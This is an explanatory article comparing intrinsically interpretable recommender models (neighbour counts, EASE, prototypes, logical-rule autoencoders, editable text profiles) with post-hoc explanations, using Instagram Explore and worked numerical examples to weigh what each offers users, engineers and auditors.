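# Interpretable recommender systems and post-hoc explanation: what each offers users and auditors

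## How recommenders choose items and what counts as an explanation

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person will see from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's home page and the products in an online shop. The modern form dates from the early 1990s. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace it to Tapestry, an email filter from the Xerox PARC laboratory that used other readers' opinions, and to GroupLens, which automated the idea in 1994. GroupLens found readers whose past ratings resembled a user's and recommended the news items these "neighbours" rated highly.

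Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people, without needing to know what the items are. Content-based filtering, the main alternative, uses the items' attributes to recommend ones similar to those the person liked before. Large services usually mix the two.

Anyone could see why GroupLens recommended an item by looking up the neighbours and their ratings. Most commercial recommenders now compute scores from learned numbers that even their own engineers can't interpret. One response is to build a recommender whose workings people can follow, and another is to keep the uninterpretable model, or "black box", and explain its output afterwards. Whether an explanation added afterwards is good enough depends on what is being explained and to whom.

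### One recommendation, step by step

Instagram's Explore page, where people find photos and videos that are new to them, is a convenient example because Meta has documented how it works. Meta (2023) described the engineering, and Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives current figures. The system starts from billions of posts. Retrieval cuts these to at most 1,500 candidates, a first round of ranking keeps 100, and a second round orders those.

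Retrieval has to be fast but need not be precise. Some candidates come from simple rules, such as "trending now", and some are posts similar to ones the user has liked or saved. Others come from a "two-tower" model, which consists of two neural networks, one for users and one for items. Each network turns data about a user or an item into an embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents that user or item. Training moves a user's embedding closer to the embeddings of posts the user engaged with. After training, the system computes the user's embedding at each visit and fetches the posts with the nearest embeddings. Because the item network uses no user data, Meta can compute all the item embeddings in advance. But the model cannot use facts about a user and an item together, which Meta says are usually the most powerful.

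The first ranking round uses another two-tower model, trained to predict which posts the larger model in the next round would rank near the top. This round can therefore drop a post because the smaller model predicted, perhaps wrongly, that the larger one would score it low.

The heavy model does not predict anything as general as "relevance". For each of the 100 remaining posts it estimates the probability of many separate actions. Meta's 2026 list has nearly thirty distinct ones, among them liking the post, saving it, following its author, watching a reel for less than three seconds and clicking "Not Interested". A formula that Meta calls the value model then combines the estimates:

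Score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (like weight × chance of a like) − ("see less" weight × chance of a "see less") + …

The model predicts the chances, and Meta sets the weights, known as engagement weights. In an invented example, post A has a 30% chance of a click, a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "see less", while post B has 20%, 10% and 1%. With weights of 1, 1 and −10, A scores 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.24 and B scores 0.20, so A comes first. If Meta doubled the weight on likes, A would score 0.28 and B 0.30, so B would come first even though the predictions hadn't changed.

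In the last step, re-ranking, the system removes or demotes posts that other models have flagged as harmful and applies rules for variety, such as not showing the same author twice in a row.

Other platforms work in much the same way. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan reconstructs the "meaningful social interactions" score that Facebook introduced in 2018. He describes it as a weighted sum of predicted interactions, with weights that staff set by hand and an adjustment for how close the user is to the poster. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* walks through X's published ranking code, which sums about sixty predictions per post.

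Only parts of a modern recommender are unreadable. The weighted sum is one line of arithmetic, and the variety rules are ordinary code. But nobody can read where the probabilities come from, or how the earlier stages reduced billions of posts to a hundred. Even the readable weights may lack a reason that anyone could state. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta tunes them partly with Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that tries out values and keeps those that do best on a chosen metric. A weight may be 3 rather than 2 only because 3 did better on that metric.

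### Matrix factorisation, and why its dimensions have no names

Collaborative filtering starts with a table of users and items. The one below, with five users and three films, is small enough to check by hand. A 1 means that the user watched the film.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | | 1 |
| d | | 1 | |
| e | | | 1 |

An empty cell means only that no viewing was recorded, not that the user disliked the film. A pair's co-occurrence count is the number of users in the table who watched both films: two for films 1 and 2, two for films 1 and 3, and one for films 2 and 3.

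A real table has millions of rows and is almost entirely empty. Matrix factorisation predicts the missing entries. It was the dominant method in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest opened in 2006 to improve the company's film recommendations. The method gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a list of k numbers. The predicted score is the dot product of the user's list and the item's list, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Training adjusts all the numbers until the dot products are close to the recorded entries.

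*Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) interprets a user's k numbers as preferences over k hidden features, and a film's k numbers as the degree to which it has each feature. Narayanan's essay has a toy version with two features, "funny" and "informative". A user with the list (2, 1) strongly likes funny videos and has a weaker liking for informative ones. A video with the list (1, 3) is slightly funny and very informative. The score for this user and video is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

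Rotating both lists by 45 degrees, as if rotating the axes of a graph, changes the user to (0.71, 2.12) and the video to (−1.41, 2.83). Their dot product is still 5, and applying the same rotation to every other user and video would leave their dot products unchanged too. But the first number now measures "funny minus informative" and the second "funny plus informative", up to a constant factor. In general, if P holds the user embeddings, Q the item embeddings, and R is any rotation, then (PR)(QR)ᵀ = PRRᵀQᵀ = PQᵀ, because a rotation times its transpose is the identity. Training usually also penalises long embeddings, but rotation does not change their lengths, so the penalty is the same for both versions. Nothing in the training procedure favours the axes "funny" and "informative" over any other rotated pair, and which pair it produces depends on chance.

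Flipping the signs of a model's dimensions produces equivalent models. *Distributed Bayesian Matrix Factorization with Limited Communication* (2017) counts 2 to the power k of them for k dimensions, which is just over a million when k is 20. The number of dimensions is also a design choice rather than a fact about users' taste. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses 20 and states that the choice was arbitrary. Some designers forbid negative numbers so that each feature can only add to a score. This looks easier to interpret, but *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) warns that there can still be enough freedom to change what the vectors appear to mean.

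A related problem affects explanations of the form "because it is similar to something you watched". A common measure of similarity between two items is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examined a training objective that penalises only the size of the products of user and item embeddings. Under this objective, one can stretch any dimension for the users and shrink it by the same factor for the items. This changes the cosines between items but leaves the model's scores the same, so the model is exactly as good as before. In the extreme case, where there are as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users, 1,000 items in five known clusters and 50 dimensions, several reasonable rescalings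 of one trained model grouped the items very differently. The more usual objective penalises user and item embeddings separately, which rules out this rescaling and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best guide to what people would call similar.

Narayanan points out that, given enough data, factorisation will find genres without genre labels. The embeddings therefore contain meaningful information, but it can't be read from individual coordinates. Instagram's two-tower networks have the same problem wherever they compare users and items by dot product, since applying the same rotation to both towers' outputs changes no score.

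### Interpretability, fidelity and justification

An intrinsically interpretable model is one whose computation a person can read, so the computation itself explains the output. A post-hoc explanation of a model's output comes from a separate method applied after training. In *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, Salmeron and Arévalo (2026) give decision trees and linear regressions as examples of intrinsically interpretable models. They also include neural networks with "attention" weights, which indicate how heavily the model draws on each past action. Including these networks is doubtful because a high attention weight does not always mark a true cause, an objection they report themselves. Their post-hoc examples include scores for how much each input contributed to the result and searches for a change in the input that would have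 changed the result. Both kinds of explanation can be local, about a single recommendation, or global, about the model's behaviour as a whole.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output. A justification is a plausible reason why an item suits a user, whether or not the model used that reason. Suppose a streaming service recommends a courtroom drama to someone "because you like legal thrillers". The person does like them, and the film is one. An engineer then deletes every legal thriller from the person's history and runs the model again, and the film stays at the top of the list. The thrillers did not cause the recommendation, so the explanation was a sound justification with little or no fidelity.

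Companies have a motive to offer a justification without explaining how the model chose the item. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Netflix and Spotify found that giving a reason makes a recommendation more persuasive, and a reason can persuade users even if the model didn't use it.

An intrinsically interpretable model's explanation cannot differ from its computation, but it covers only the stage where the model is used. If the ranker at the end of Instagram's funnel were perfectly interpretable, its explanation would account for the order of 100 posts without showing how earlier stages selected them.

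Comparisons of readable and unreadable models also need a measure of accuracy, and the usual one is NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), where k is now the length of the recommended list. Researchers hide some of each user's recorded choices and have the model produce its list. Each hidden item that appears in position i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) to the total, so first place adds 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. For a user with one hidden item, an NDCG@10 of 0.5 means the model put it third. A model scores well by matching what people chose in the past, and they chose partly from what an earlier recommender had shown them.

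### Who is asking

A user who questions a recommendation wants to know why that item appeared, and often what to change to see fewer like it. The answer has to be short and specific to that user. A faithful answer can only be so satisfying, because often a post ranks above another only because the user was slightly more likely to engage with it, and both probabilities were small. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with any given recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

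Engineers want to know what caused an error. If a post that should have reached a user did not, retrieval may have missed it, the small ranking model may have cut it, the large one may have scored it too low, a weight may have counted against it, or a variety rule may have dropped it at the end. Explaining the large model's score does not help if the post never reached that model. Engineers can handle technical detail that would confuse a user, but they need fidelity, because a plausible but wrong explanation leads them to fix the wrong part. They also have many systems to check, since Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes the same kind of funnel behind many other parts of Instagram, including those that determine which comments surface and which notifications count as important.

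An auditor, who may be a regulator, an academic or a journalist, wants to know what the system favours and for whom. Individual explanations do not answer this, because it is a question about a population. Narayanan recalls that many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, with Black users seeing an image of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask its customers for their race. Both could be right, because viewing history carries enough information about race for a model to pick up the pattern without being told anyone's race. "Because of what you watched" would have been a faithful explanation for each of those users, but it would not have revealed the pattern. A list of inputs does not answer the auditor's question either. Meta publishes the actions that Explore predicts and the main signals behind each prediction,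 but not the weights, so an outsider cannot work out from the list what the system favours.

The proposals for making recommenders answerable to these people fall into five positions.

- Build the model so that a person can read each score directly, as a sum or a count of recorded behaviour.
- Have the system write a description of the user's tastes in ordinary language, recommend from that text, and let the user edit it.
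- Keep the most accurate black box available and use a separate method to explain its recommendations afterwards.
- Train the black box as usual, then extract from its embeddings a set of features that each have one meaning and that people can turn up or down.
- Leave the internals aside and test how the system behaves, by controlling what goes in and recording what comes out.

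## The case for models whose scores can be read directly

The best-known argument for readable models comes from work on courts and hospitals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of training a black box and then training a second, simpler model to explain it. She wants teams to build a readable model in the first place.

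### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model built to reproduce most of what the black box does. If it reproduced everything, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone looking at a single case cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that this person can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

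A second model may agree with the original on nearly every output yet reach those outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. A film service could make the same mistake, because a second model that explains recommendations by users' ages might closely match a black box that has only processed viewing histories.

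Post-hoc explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps of the regions of a photograph that mattered most to an image classifier. The map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither shows why the classifier chose the dog. Explanations also give an engineer looking for a fault two models to check, the original and the one that explains it.

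The argument is strongest against second models that imitate the first, and weaker against statements about a single output, such as "without these two films in your history, this one would not have made the list". The deletion test from the courtroom-drama example can show that such a statement is exactly true, even though the statement captures very little of how the model works. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason, which is that several changes may each reverse a decision, and the system lacks information about which would be easiest for the person to make.

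Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Her theory is that a finite data set often permits many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and expects a large one to contain at least one model that a person can read. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features. In one example, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

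### How much of the argument carries over to recommendation

Rudin limits the paper mainly to high-stakes decisions and to troubleshooting. A film recommendation is not a high-stakes decision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes the same distinction, lists online advertising and handwriting recognition among the low-stakes uses for which machine learning was developed. A bad film suggestion harms a user little more than a bad advert does. The posts in a feed may together do harm that none does alone, but Rudin's argument concerns errors in individual decisions.

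The troubleshooting argument applies in full to recommender systems, since engineers need explanations that match what the model does, whatever the model is for. Engineers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou give troubleshooting as one of their reasons for wanting interpretability, writing in *Enhancing Interpretability and Effectiveness in Recommendation with Numerical Features* that it helps the people who maintain a system to diagnose and refine it (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

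Rudin's optimism about accuracy is harder to transfer to recommenders. The rearrest data have a few columns that mean something on their own, while a recommender's table has a column for every item. A column such as "Watched film 1" is clear, but there may be tens of thousands like it, and no short selection would serve every user. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the general objection that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites an argument from clinical medicine that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

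There is also no agreed test for whether a model is interpretable. *No silver bullet* observes that the term has no rigorous definition and probably never will. Rudin accepts that the definition has to vary by field and describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together to models with a single light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise when a certain input rises. The recommenders below fall at different points on this spectrum.

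### Counting neighbours

GroupLens looked for similar users, whereas item-to-item methods look for similar items. They score a new film by adding up its similarity to each film in the user's history. The simplest measure of similarity is the co-occurrence count. In the table of five users and three films, user d has watched only film 2. Film 3 scores 1 for this user, and film 1 scores 2 because two people who watched film 2 also watched film 1. Anyone with access to the data can identify those two people as users a and b. Of the designs in this section, this one takes the fewest steps to trace a score back to recorded behaviour.

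Adding up overlaps can count the same viewer more than once. For example, user a has watched films 1 and 2. Film 3 shares users b and c with film 1 and user b with film 2, so its score for user a is 2 + 1 = 3, which counts b twice. In a real catalogue, where popular films share viewers with almost everything, one score can count the same viewer hundreds of times.

### EASE, worked by hand

Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, keeps the readable sum but learns the numbers that go into it. An autoencoder is a model that learns to reproduce its own input. Steck's version, EASE, gives every ordered pair of items i and j a weight B_ij, and the score of item j for a user is the sum of B_ij over all the items i in the user's history. Training chooses the weights that minimise

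‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², with B_ii = 0 for every item.

X is the table of users and items. The first term is the total squared error when the model tries to reproduce the table, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The condition B_ii = 0 stops each film from simply predicting itself, which would reproduce the table perfectly and recommend nothing new. Most recommenders reach their numbers by gradual adjustment, but this problem has an exact solution:

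P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, and B_ij = −P_ij / P_jj for i ≠ j.

XᵀX is the table of co-occurrence counts, with each film's total number of viewers on the diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. For the three films, XᵀX has the rows (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3). With λ = 1, each diagonal entry rises from 3 to 4. Inverting the result gives

P = 1/36 × [ (15, −6, −6), (−6, 12, 0), (−6, 0, 12) ].

The weight from film 1 to film 2 is 6/12 = 0.5. In the other direction the divisor is film 1's own diagonal entry, so the weight is 6/15 = 0.4. The full set is:

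| Film in the history | Weight towards film 1 | Weight towards film 2 | Weight towards film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Film 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Film 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

User a's score for film 3 is now 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, all of it from film 1. For user d, film 1 scores 0.4 and film 3 scores 0, even though films 2 and 3 share a viewer.

The zero arises because film 1 already accounts for that shared viewer. Film 1 has three viewers, two of whom watched film 2 and two of whom watched film 3. With λ added to the number of viewers, the expected overlap between films 2 and 3, based on their links with film 1, is (2 × 2) / (3 + 1) = 1. The actual overlap is also 1 (user b), so once the model has taken account of film 1, knowing that someone watched film 2 adds nothing to its prediction about film 3.

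Steck states the principle for an idealised case in which the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and training uses no penalty. In that case, a zero in P means that two items are independent given all the others, whereas a zero covariance means only that they are independent when the others are ignored. Steck therefore regards the inverted table as the conceptually correct measure of similarity and the usual neighbour methods as heuristics based on the wrong measure. Viewing records consist of zeros and ones, so the result is only an approximate guide to what the weights mean.

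The weight of exactly zero also depends on λ. With λ = 0, the expected overlap is 4/3, which exceeds the observed overlap of one viewer, and the weight from film 2 to film 3 is −0.2. With λ = 2, the expected overlap is 4/5 and the weight is about +0.05. So a reader could conclude that film 2 counts against film 3, for it, or not at all, depending on a setting that engineers choose for accuracy. Having only five users exaggerates the effect, but λ also matters in real data, where Steck's best values ranged from about 200 to 3,000.

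This makes it risky to read a weight as a fact about two films. *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss* (2026) calls models of this family uniquely transparent because each weight measures how much item i contributes to predicting item j. The weights do measure this, by construction. The paper adds that a larger weight, whatever its sign, indicates more closely related items, but this does not follow. Films 2 and 3 share an audience but have a weight of zero, because the weight measures what one film adds to the prediction when the model already has all the others.

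About 60% of the weights were also negative on every data set Steck tried, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy. An accurate explanation of an EASE recommendation therefore has to include the films that counted against it, which the familiar "because you watched" line leaves out.

### Product aspects and typical users

EASE has no embeddings, so it avoids matrix factorisation's problem of dimensions with no clear meaning. Other models keep embeddings but are designed to give their dimensions a meaning.

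*Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014) takes names for factors from product reviews. Software first extracts the aspects that reviewers mention, such as a phone's battery or screen, and the opinions they express. The model then ties dimensions of the factorisation to these aspects. According to the survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), this allows explanations of the form "you are interested in this feature, and this product performs well on it". The model also produces "disrecommendations", which warn users that a product is weak on something they care about.

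Naming the axes solves the rotation problem, because rotated axes would no longer match their labels. But the model also keeps some hidden features for patterns that the reviews do not capture. In an invented example, a phone scores 0.8 on the named aspects and 0.4 on the hidden ones, and a rival scores 0.7 and 0.6. The rival wins by 1.3 to 1.2. An explanation based on the rival's battery would describe a real part of the calculation, but the hidden features put the rival first. *The FacT* (2019) objects more broadly to explaining latent factors through reviews, neighbours or topics, because nobody knows how faithful such explanations are to the model. Naming the axes also depends on text, and Salmeron and Arévalo note that models built on item attributes work less well where such information is sparse or unstructured.

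Prototype models need no text. A prototype is an extra list of numbers, in the same space as the embeddings, that represents a typical user or item. *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (2024) describes ProtoMF, which represents each user and item by its similarity to the prototypes. Two additional training terms keep prototypes out of empty regions of the space, where they would resemble nobody. One pulls each prototype towards the real user who most resembles it, and the other pulls each user towards the nearest prototype.

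Rotation does not change similarities of this kind, so "close to prototype 7" means the same thing in every rotated version of the model. A person still has to interpret prototype 7 by looking at the nearest users or films and guessing what they have in common. Rudin's favourite prototype model classifies photographs of birds, and its prototypes are pieces of real photographs, so a reader can compare the head of a sparrow in the new picture with the head in the prototype. A reader cannot compare two lists of learned numbers by eye in this way, and so can see that the model placed a user near prototype 7 but not why.

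*Hierarchical Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Collaborative Filtering* (2023) points out that ProtoMF relates users to user prototypes and items to item prototypes but does not show how the two sets relate to each other. The paper's own model groups users and items into clusters, groups those into larger clusters, and keeps latent numbers only for the clusters at the top. *UIPC-MF* (2023) fills the gap more directly by learning a connection weight between each user prototype and each item prototype. A reader can see, for example, that closeness to one type of user raises the scores of items close to one type of film. Thirty prototypes on each side would need only 900 weights, which an analyst could go through in an afternoon, but the analyst would still have to guess what each prototype represents.

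### LIA and its logical rules

A weighted sum over single films cannot represent a combination, such as having watched three particular films but not a fourth. *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (Pan, Wei and Zhu, 2026) replaces the single films with logical rules. Its model, LIA, starts from the same row of zeros and ones as EASE and computes a score in four steps.

1. Every rule has a weight between −1 and 1 for every item. A weight above 0.5 adds the condition "the user has this item", and a weight below −0.5 adds "the user does not have this item". Anything in between leaves the item out of the rule.
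2. Every rule has a gate, which is one further learned number. If the gate is positive, the rule is an AND and is true only when all its conditions hold. Otherwise it is an OR and is true when at least one of them holds.
3. The rule outputs 1 if it is true for the user and 0 if it is false.
4. Every item has a weight for every rule. The item's score is the sum of its weights for the rules that came out true, plus a constant for the item.

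Using the sign for negation avoids giving the model a second copy of the input with zeros and ones swapped, which would double the number of rule weights. Training normally adjusts each number slightly and needs the output to change smoothly in response, but the hard switches in steps 1 to 3 make the output jump. LIA therefore computes its outputs with the hard rules but takes the direction of each adjustment from a smooth approximation. The finished model uses only the hard rules, so the rules a person reads are the ones that produce the scores.

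Pan and colleagues illustrate this with LIA's recommendation of *The Green Mile* to a user who had watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. They show two rules that add to the score. The AND rule requires all three of those films and adds 0.87. The OR rule requires at least one of *Shawshank*, *The Godfather*, *Schindler's List* and *Goodfellas* and adds 0.72, for a combined 1.59.

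A reader can use these rules to work out how changes to the user's history would affect the score. If the user deleted *Forrest Gump*, the AND rule would become false and its 0.87 would disappear, while the OR rule would remain true. Deleting *Shawshank* would have the same effect, since *Schindler's List* would keep the OR rule true. Anyone who satisfies the AND rule also satisfies the OR rule, so the 0.87 is in effect a bonus for having watched the full set.

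Other rules are less informative than they look. The paper's diagram of the method includes a rule that subtracts 0.55 from an item's score if the user has watched item 78 *or has not watched item 56*. In the film data that Pan and colleagues used for the *Green Mile* example, the average user had watched less than 5% of the films, so a condition like "has not watched item 56" will usually hold for nearly everyone. An OR rule containing such a condition appears to describe taste, but it changes nearly every user's score by the same amount. LIA discards rules that are true for all users or for none, but it keeps a rule with even one exception.

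The last step is also closer to a weighted vote than to the soft OR that Pan and colleagues describe, in which an item gains support whenever a relevant rule is true. In the arithmetic, two true rules count for more than one, and a rule with a negative weight can cancel another's support.

### Tracing one score and understanding the whole model

LIA performed best with about 2,000 rules, scoring slightly above three black-box models. Pan and colleagues describe a rule set of this size as "human-inspectable". Reading it at one rule a minute would take more than 33 hours. The reader would also have to consider an output weight for each combination of a rule and an item, or 7.4 million weights for the 3,706 films in the larger film data set. EASE has no rules, but it has a weight for every ordered pair of items. That makes about 316 million weights for the 17,769 films in Steck's Netflix data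 and 1.7 billion for the data set of 41,140 songs.

Both models do allow local traceability, meaning that a person can follow every step of the exact calculation from one score back to the user's recorded actions. Troubleshooting requires this exactness, which also applies to comparisons between items. To find out why EASE ranked one film above another, an engineer subtracts one film's weights from the other's and sees how much each film in the user's history contributed to the gap.

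Even so, one trace may be too long to take in. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The average user in the Netflix data had watched about 120 films, so a typical EASE score is a sum of about 120 numbers, many of them negative. A display of the five largest would show those five accurately, but the omitted numbers could add up to more.

Rudin's answer for large models is to show people only the part that settles their case, which works for some decisions but not for LIA's recommendations. A bank might refuse a loan if the applicant meets any one of several hundred combinations of conditions. The full model would run to pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one combination they met, because one is enough for a refusal. In LIA, no single rule is enough for a recommendation. A film's score depends on all the rules that are true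 for the user, and whether the film reaches the list also depends on the scores of all the other films.

The weights are harder to trace than the scores. With three films, a reader can work out that film 1 explains the zero between films 2 and 3. In the Netflix data, each weight between two films depends on their links with 17,767 others, so a reader can see the weight but cannot easily tell which viewing patterns produced it. Neighbour counts are easier to trace because anyone can check each count against the people it includes, although the total counts some of them twice.

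A person with global comprehension of a model can predict roughly how it will treat users and items they have not looked up, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Being able to trace any single score does not provide this comprehension. *Hierarchical Matrix Factorization* makes the same criticism of neighbour-style reasons, because they apply to one user or item at a time and become harder to summarise as the data grow.

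Srisoparp and Ponnoprat (2026), in *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders*, try to extract such a summary from models like EASE. They take the matrix P, reverse its signs, blank out the diagonal and find the few strongest patterns in what remains. The rotation problem returns here, and they resolve it by assuming that topic weights are never negative and that every topic has an "anchor", an item that belongs only to that topic. They prove that, under these assumptions, only one set of topics fits an idealised version of the data, apart from the topics' order and scale.

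The topics are easy to recognise. From a set of film ratings, the method produced 18, including Disney animation, 1980s comedy and Clint Eastwood westerns. From Amazon's music data, it produced one topic of Metallica albums and another of KISS albums. Some topics are based on very few users. By Srisoparp and Ponnoprat's measure, a topic made up of one crime series, the Women's Murder Club, had the effective support of about eight users. These topics come from a variant of EASE that limits the influence of very active users. On three of the six data sets, plain EASE produced significantly worse topics, and far fewer users supported them.

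Rudin's objection also applies to this summary. The recommender computes its scores from the full matrix, not from the 18 topics, so the topics are an explanation of a readable model and can be inconsistent with it. The quality measure is higher for topics whose leading items differ from those of other topics and often occur together in users' histories. It does not measure how much of the scoring the topics account for.

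Vančura and Spišák (2026) avoid this by putting the summary inside the model. They modified ELSA, a production-grade linear autoencoder with embeddings, so that each embedding has only a few active dimensions. The items active on a dimension form a readable segment of the catalogue, which a service could show as a row on its home page. Because the model uses these dimensions to retrieve candidates, the segments are part of the computation. Vančura and Spišák cut the embeddings to a tenth of their size without losing accuracy.

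Kuaishou's engineers chose a much lighter constraint. Their ranker is still a deep neural network that nobody can read, but they train it to respect certain one-way relationships, such as giving a video with more likes a higher score, other things being equal. For each training example, the system makes copies with one numerical feature moved slightly up or down, and it penalises the network if the scores come out in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting recommender has served hundreds of millions of users. A person can understand "more likes, higher score" without following the calculations, and the rule is meant to hold for every video. But the penalty only discourages violations, so the network may still break the rule in particular cases, and the rule doesn't specify how much a like raises the score.

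## The case for recommending from an editable text description of the user

A person can trace an EASE score back to the films behind it, but the trace is a list of numbers, and they can correct the score only by changing their viewing history. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the user's embedding with a short description in ordinary language. The system would write the description, the user could edit it, and the recommender would use only that text. They call such a text "scrutable", meaning short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly.

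The first part of the proposal turns ratings, reviews or viewing times into a text summary of limited length, and the second ranks items using only that summary. A longer summary can hold more about a person's tastes but takes more effort to check.

Radlinski and colleagues illustrate the idea with a user who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and disliked *The Hangover*. The system infers, among other things, that this person likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. The user corrects the second inference, explaining that they dislike drunken behaviour but welcome more refined romantic comedies. The system then recommends *Roman Holiday*. With a conventional recommender, the user would have had to find and rate several such comedies to make the same correction. Users can also describe wishes that their past behaviour doesn't show, and new users can write a description before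 they have any history.

The proposal depends on the recommender using only the text. An earlier system that Balog helped develop also showed users sentences about their tastes and let them remove parts, but its recommender used numerical weights that the sentences left out. Radlinski and colleagues allow one possible exception, a record of items the user already knows, since no short text could list every film someone has watched.

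Their own evidence was slight. They gave the language model LaMDA three sample descriptions with matching recommendations, then new one-line descriptions such as "space exploration movies that are funny". Its recommendations were mostly sensible and came with reasons, but it recommended *Se7en* for revealing the killer from the beginning, which the film does not do. One line about a single interest is also much easier to work from than a description of everything a person likes.

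### From a written profile to a ranked list

*TEARS* (Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert, 2024) presents a fuller version for films and books. GPT-4-turbo receives up to 50 of a user's ratings, with titles and genres, and writes a profile of about 170 words. The instructions forbid mentioning titles or ratings, so the profile has to describe the user's tastes. A smaller language model turns the profile into an embedding, which a decoder uses to score every item.

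TEARS also makes a second embedding directly from the ratings, using a conventional autoencoder, and mixes the two:

z = α × z_text + (1 − α) × z_history

The system uses only the text at α = 1 and only the history at α = 0. Averaging two separately trained embeddings would normally be meaningless, because their dimensions need not correspond. TEARS therefore adds a training term based on optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution of embeddings would have to be moved to match the other. Minimizing this term brings the two distributions closer together.

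On the Netflix data, text-only versions trained without the history embedding reached an NDCG@20 of 0.491 at best, compared with 0.540 for the strongest conventional autoencoder. Training the text encoder alongside the history embedding raised the text-only score to 0.509, and the mixture reached 0.544. When Penaloza and colleagues replaced the profile with a tally of the genres each user had liked, the tally scored 0.497 without the history embedding, slightly above the 0.491 for prose.

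Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, stay closer to the original proposal by scoring items from the text alone. In their system, CCBR, multimodal models describe clothing photographs, film trailers or song clips, and a language model combines the descriptions of a user's items into a profile. These models do not receive titles or artists' names, which keeps anything they learned about a famous film during training out of the profile. The text encoder first learns to predict the mix of tags, such as genres or colours, in the user's history. It then learns to place each profile close to the embedding that an existing recommender gives the same user, and far from other users' embeddings.

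The text-only version was less accurate than EASE, by a margin that varied widely. Its NDCG@100 was 0.463 against EASE's 0.491 for films, 0.221 against 0.262 for clothes, and 0.327 against 0.452 for music. A different text encoder raised the music score to 0.378, so the text contained useful information that the first encoder did not capture.

For users whose history it has, CCBR can also replace the text embedding with an average of item embeddings. Öncel and colleagues recommend this when accuracy matters more. A service that did this could show users a profile that had no effect on their recommendations.

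### Editing the profile

One can test whether a profile explains the recommendations by editing it and seeing whether they change as the text implies. Deleting "enjoys horror" should reduce the number of horror films, and writing "dislikes horror" should reduce it at least as much. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should make little difference. If the recommendations do not respond like this, the profile is at best a justification. Radlinski and colleagues suggest measuring scrutability similarly, by how well an edit achieves the result the user wanted.

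For TEARS, Penaloza and colleagues had GPT identify each user's favourite and least favourite genres and rewrite the profile to swap them. They measured the effect with a version of NDCG that is higher when films of a given genre are nearer the top of the list. In one text-only test on film ratings, the score for the formerly disliked genre changed by 0.74 and the score for the former favourite by 0.47. Without the optimal-transport term, the changes were 0.41 and 0.26. GPT also made smaller edits, replacing one sentence with a mention of the themes of an item ranked between 100th and 500th. The item typically rose by tens of places.

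Giving the text more weight made the recommendations easier to control, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of α. The accuracy figures come from the unedited profiles, because no data set records what people would have chosen if their tastes had been swapped. These tests can therefore show that the list changed as requested, but not that a user would prefer the new list.

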